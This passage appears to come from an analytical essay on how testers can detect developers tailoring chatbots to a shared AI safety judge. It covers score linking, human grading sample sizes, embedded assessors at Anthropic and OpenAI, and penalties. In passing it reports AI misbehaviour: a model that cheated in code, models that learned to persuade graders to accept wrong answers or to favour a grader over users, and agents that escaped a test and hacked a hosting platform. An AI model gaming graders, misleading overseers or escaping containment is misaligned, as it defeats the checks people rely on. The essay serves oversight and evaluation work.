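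The Dutch experience was also mixed. De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* that errors were more likely in first-year audits, but that rotation had broad support, including among auditors.

The comparison with safety judges has limits. An auditor needs time to understand a new client, while a judge model can grade a chatbot it has never graded before. The model doesn't depend on the chatbot's developer for fees, although the organization that runs the model may. Companies change auditors at different times, so a new auditor's mistake affects one client, whereas a new shared judge can change every developer's grade on the same day.

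Replacing a judge carries a risk similar to that of errors in a new auditor's first year, because a tester knows less about a new judge's mistakes than about those of a judge it has used for years. The EU requires the outgoing auditor to leave a hand-over file for its successor. A tester could do something similar by saving the answers the old judge graded incorrectly, with the correct labels, and checking the new judge on them before using it.

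### Comparing scores from two judges

Suppose a chatbot had a violation rate of 3 percent last year, and its successor has a rate of 4.4 percent this year under a new judge. The successor may be less safe, or the new judge may be stricter. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns Petri users that changing the rubric between runs invalidates the comparison unless they rerun every system with the new rubric.

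Replacing the judge model is easier to correct for, because Petri can regrade saved transcripts with another model. If the tester has kept all of last year's answers, it can regrade them with the new judge and compare the results directly. If it has kept answers from only a few reference systems, it can regrade those to link the old judge's scale to the new one's.

| Reference system | Old judge | New judge |
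|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3.5% |
| B | 4% | 6.5% |
| C | 6% | 9.5% |

The answers are the same in both columns, so only the judges can account for the differences. All three systems fit the line

new rate = 0.5 + 1.5 × old rate

Last year's chatbot, which scored 3 percent under the old judge, would therefore have scored about 5 percent under the new one. Its successor's 4.4 percent is an improvement, even though the published figure went up. A straight line is reasonable if each judge misses a constant share of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a constant share of safe ones.

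Dividing by a reference system's score, as AILuminate does, isn't enough to correct for the change of judge. If system A is the reference, last year's chatbot had a ratio of 3/2, or 1.5, which is graded Fair. Under the new judge, the same answers would have a ratio of 5/3.5, or 1.43, which is graded Good.

The link fails if developers had tailored the reference systems to the old judge. Suppose tailoring had halved their rates under that judge, to 1, 2 and 3 percent, but made no difference under the new one. The line would then be

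new rate = 0.5 + 3 × old rate

The tester would convert the 3 percent score of last year's untailored chatbot to 9.5 percent, although the new judge would have given it only 5 percent. A successor that scored 7 percent would look like an improvement even though it was worse. The tester would have no warning, because the three reference systems would fit the wrong line as perfectly as the right one.

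Reference systems should therefore be ones that developers finished before the old judge existed or whose training the tester can check. The tester also needs to keep them unchanged, which favours publicly downloadable models over commercial ones that a company may update or withdraw.

If the link between the old and new judges' scores is sound, changing judges can also expose tailoring. Suppose a chatbot scores 3 percent under the old judge and 8 percent under the new one, when the line predicts 5. In a test of 12,000 answers, that gap is far too large to be chance. The developer may have tailored the chatbot to the old judge, or the new judge may wrongly flag the chatbot's style. Someone would have to read the answers on which the two judges disagree to tell which explanation is right.

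## What do human grading, inspection and penalties add?

Human graders who read the answers two judges disagree on can also read a sample of the answers both judges pass. This is the most direct check on a shared judge, because it shows how many of the approved answers from systems now on sale are unsafe. The judge's original validation covered older systems, and its accuracy may have fallen since developers adopted it.

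Developers can hire graders too, but they can't easily use them in a training loop. The model that learned to praise its own refusals trained on more than a million scored answers. At five minutes per answer, one person working full time would need about 42 years to grade a million. Developers get around this by training reward models to imitate human grades, but these models have blind spots that human graders don't.

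### A grading procedure

Every few months, the tester could send fresh prompts to the current version of each chatbot and have the judge grade the answers. The tester would then draw a random sample of the answers that passed, taking extra from those the judge rated safest, because successful tailoring moves bad answers into that group. Experts would grade the sample in random order, without seeing the developer's name or the judge's verdict. The tester would then compare the share of unsafe answers across developers.

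Suppose the judge passes 11,760 of a chatbot's 12,000 answers, and the graders find the following.

| Judge's rating | Answers passed | Answers graded | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 4,000 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Other passes | 7,760 | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The graders found 32 unsafe answers among 800, or 4 percent, but that overstates the problem because the tester oversampled the worse group. Weighting each group by its real size gives

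(5% × 4,000 + 1% × 7,760) ÷ 11,760 ≈ 2.4%

A good judge should make the fewest mistakes on the answers it is surest about, but this one makes five times as many. If this pattern appears in every developer's answers, the judge probably has an ordinary blind spot. If it appears in only one developer's answers, the tester has reason to ask how that developer's chatbot was trained.

### How many answers to grade

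Say that in the last round 2 percent of the answers rated safest were unsafe, and the tester wants to notice a rise to 5 percent. The number of answers to grade in each round is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. With these rates,

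n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585

This assumes that the answers are independent. If the prompts come in groups of five on the same subject, and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 1.4 times as many prompts, or about 820.

The obvious objection to human grading is its cost. If a doctor takes ten minutes per answer and charges $150 an hour, grading 585 answers costs about $14,600 per developer, or $290,000 for 20 developers. A large tester could afford that, but detecting the same rise separately in each of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories would cost about $3.5 million a round. Even NIST had people grade only 22 requests for one of its 2025 contests. A tester with less money could grade one or two categories per round, chosen at random after developers have submitted their systems.

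### When graders disagree or are fooled

Graders also make mistakes, and even experts disagree. Crucible describes a disagreement among its own researchers over a pair of reports. Suppose each grader misses 20 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly marks 2 percent of safe ones as unsafe. True unsafe rates of 2 and 5 percent would then be measured as 3.6 and 5.9 percent. Because the gap is narrower, the tester would need about 1,290 answers per round instead of 585.

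With three independent graders and a majority vote, the measured rates would be 1.9 and 4.6 percent, and about 680 answers would be enough. That takes about 2,040 gradings, so a tester who only wants to detect a change does better with one grader and more answers. A tester who wants to publish the rate should use three graders.

More graders won't help if a system has learned to persuade people. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to earn human-style approval and then had people check the answers under a time limit. The models got little or no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often (about 24 percentage points more on reading-comprehension questions and 18 more on programming). The blogger who tested Claude Fable 5.2 also believed the model at first and recognized its cheating only from the code. Graders therefore need time and something to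 check an answer against, such as a medical reference.

### People write the criteria, AI applies them

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues against asking people to confirm an AI judge's verdicts, though this would take less work than grading from scratch. Dietz cites research in which people who saw the machine's answer first agreed with it even when it was wrong. But Dietz also thinks that grading without help is hard, because a single number for a long answer is difficult to choose and interpret, and graders tend to change their standards as they work.

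In Dietz's alternative tool, an expert reads answers from anonymous systems in random order, highlights what matters and writes notes. The expert marks each point, called a nugget, as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model may tidy the wording but may not propose nuggets. The model then searches every system's answers for each nugget and shows the expert the matching passages, so the expert can reword a nugget that matches too much or too little.

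For the question about blood-pressure tablets, a pharmacist might write two nuggets: the answer must tell the person not to stop taking them without medical advice, and it must not claim that a two-week break is harmless. Adding a disclaimer to the bad answer might satisfy the first nugget, but the answer would still violate the second. A buyer who disagreed with the grade could see which nugget caused it.

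The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no test of whether it makes grades more accurate. Developers could exploit the model that does the matching, much as Crucible exploited AutoARGUE's checks. The experts take their ideas partly from the systems' own answers, so they may overlook a danger that no system mentions. In the last step, experts can adjust the weights after seeing the ranking. This can expose a badly worded nugget, but it also lets them keep adjusting until the system they expected to win comes first.

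### What an inspector can see

Human grading can show that a judge misses more of one developer's unsafe answers than of others', but not whether training on the judge is the reason. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the same complaint about alignment benchmarks in general, that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

The developer's records could settle much of this. The training code shows which models supplied the rewards, the data records show which judge filtered the examples, and the evaluation logs show how many versions the developer scored before choosing one. For instance, if the invented chatbot was the best of 27 versions, the tester would know to expect about 30 more violations on a new set of prompts.

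An inspector can also compare checkpoints from different stages of training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues (mentioned in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Someone who sees only the released model can't observe that trend. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests have usually come too late, on the final version shortly before release.

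But records have gaps. A developer could train on a model closely related to the judge, or buy data that a contractor had already filtered with the judge. Developers also don't always know what happened in their own training. For example, Anthropic accidentally trained on Claude Mythos's reasoning.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Until recently, outside evaluators worked on terms that would have made such an inspection hard to carry out or report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*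 is a precedent for deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

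A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research and METR. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

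| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase |
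| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and reward hacking | Six weeks; OpenAI can ask for redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

None of these assessments is designed to check whether a developer trained on a shared judge, but some of the access would allow it. Apollo Research can look at training data and records of training interventions, and METR can sample checkpoints and answers from the training run. Transluce can read many transcripts from past training and evaluation. It can also request more access, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

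The first report under Anthropic's new terms shows how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about judges. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". On the same day, December 4, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

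Redaction may matter less for tailoring, because competitors learn very little from a statement that a company did or didn't train on AILuminate's practice prompts, whereas details of how fast its research is going could help them.

Critics doubt that the assessors are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has strong social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. The criticism of OpenAI is mostly about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders. Transluce agrees that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

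Inspections can also be too short. A developer that knows the inspectors will leave after six weeks can train on the judge in the seventh. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but if a chatbot was tailored to a judge, buyers should at least learn that the original grade was wrong, even if the developer has since retrained the chatbot.

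### When tailoring pays

Inspection changes behaviour only if something follows from it. A developer who cares only about money will tailor a system when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a Very Good grade would earn a developer $4 million more profit than a Good one. The tester inspects one developer in five each year and detects tailoring half the time, so the chance of detection is 10 percent. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make tailoring unprofitable. If the tester can only remove the chatbot from its listings, and this costs the developer $30 million, the expected loss is $3 million and tailoring is still profitable. Inspecting two developers in five would raise the expected loss to $6 million and make tailoring unprofitable.

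Mistaken findings weaken deterrence because honest developers are penalized too. If inspectors wrongly accuse 2 percent of honest developers, tailoring raises the chance of a penalty by only 8 points, from 2 to 10 percent. The penalty must then exceed $50 million to deter tailoring, and at that level an honest developer can expect to lose $1 million a year. Harsh penalties also attract sabotage, as website owners learned when others planted links to get their sites penalized. A developer could similarly scatter a benchmark's test items across the web, hoping they end up in a competitor's training data.

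The tester could ask each developer to declare which judges it used in training and how many versions it scored. Penalizing false declarations would be easier and fairer than penalizing tailoring, because penalties can't deter tailoring that nobody intended. Developers could still train on a judge, but buyers would know not to treat that judge's grade as independent evidence.

### Who could impose a penalty?

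The tester can act fastest, by attaching a warning to a result as SPEC did or removing a model as Arena does. MLCommons has less to enforce with AILuminate. It presents its benchmarks as a guide to development, and its public description of them includes no penalty for training on the tests. Since the practice prompts are meant to help developers improve their systems, a ban on training would need a way to distinguish practice from tailoring a system to the test.

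Buyers could write the declaration into their contracts, which would let a hospital claim damages if the declaration turned out to be false. The hospital would still depend on an inspector to discover that it was false.

Public law covers parts of the problem. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It treats keeping test data out of training as part of a sound evaluation, but this applies to the test items and not to training on a judge's verdicts. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros the maximum is 600 million, and even with a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected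 fine at that maximum would exceed the gain in the example. But a flattering grade on a voluntary benchmark doesn't by itself break the Act.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a violation had a 10 percent chance of being detected, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it probably would not cover a developer that misreported how it got a good grade for medical advice. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also covers false statements by large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither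 state law was written for benchmark scores. Ordinary rules against deceptive advertising may be more useful, because they apply to any claim that misleads customers.

### Evidence from real use

Events after release provide a check that no developer can fully prepare for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which staff using a model built for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

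Incident reports could do the same for a shared judge. When someone reports a harmful answer, the tester can run the judge on it. If the judge passes the answer, it may have a blind spot. The tester can then write new prompts on that subject and have people grade every developer's answers.

Counting reports is a much worse way to compare chatbots. Suppose one chatbot gives 50,000 unsafe medical answers a year and one in 1,000 leads to a report, which makes 50 reports. Another gives 100,000, but its tone is so reassuring that only one in 4,000 leads to a report, which makes 25. The second chatbot gives twice as many unsafe answers but gets half as many reports, and its reassuring tone may also have led the judge to rate it as safer.

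Reporting rules also focus on disasters, and few people would think to report bad advice about blood-pressure tablets. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The chair of a British parliamentary committee later asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

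Testers can look at real use without waiting for complaints. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to a new model before its release. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how models would behave after launch and made the models less likely to recognize a test. By grading a sample of the replies that the shared judge had passed, people could measure the harms it missed on questions users actually ask. The developer holds those conversations, so an outside tester would need an inspector's access to draw its own sample.
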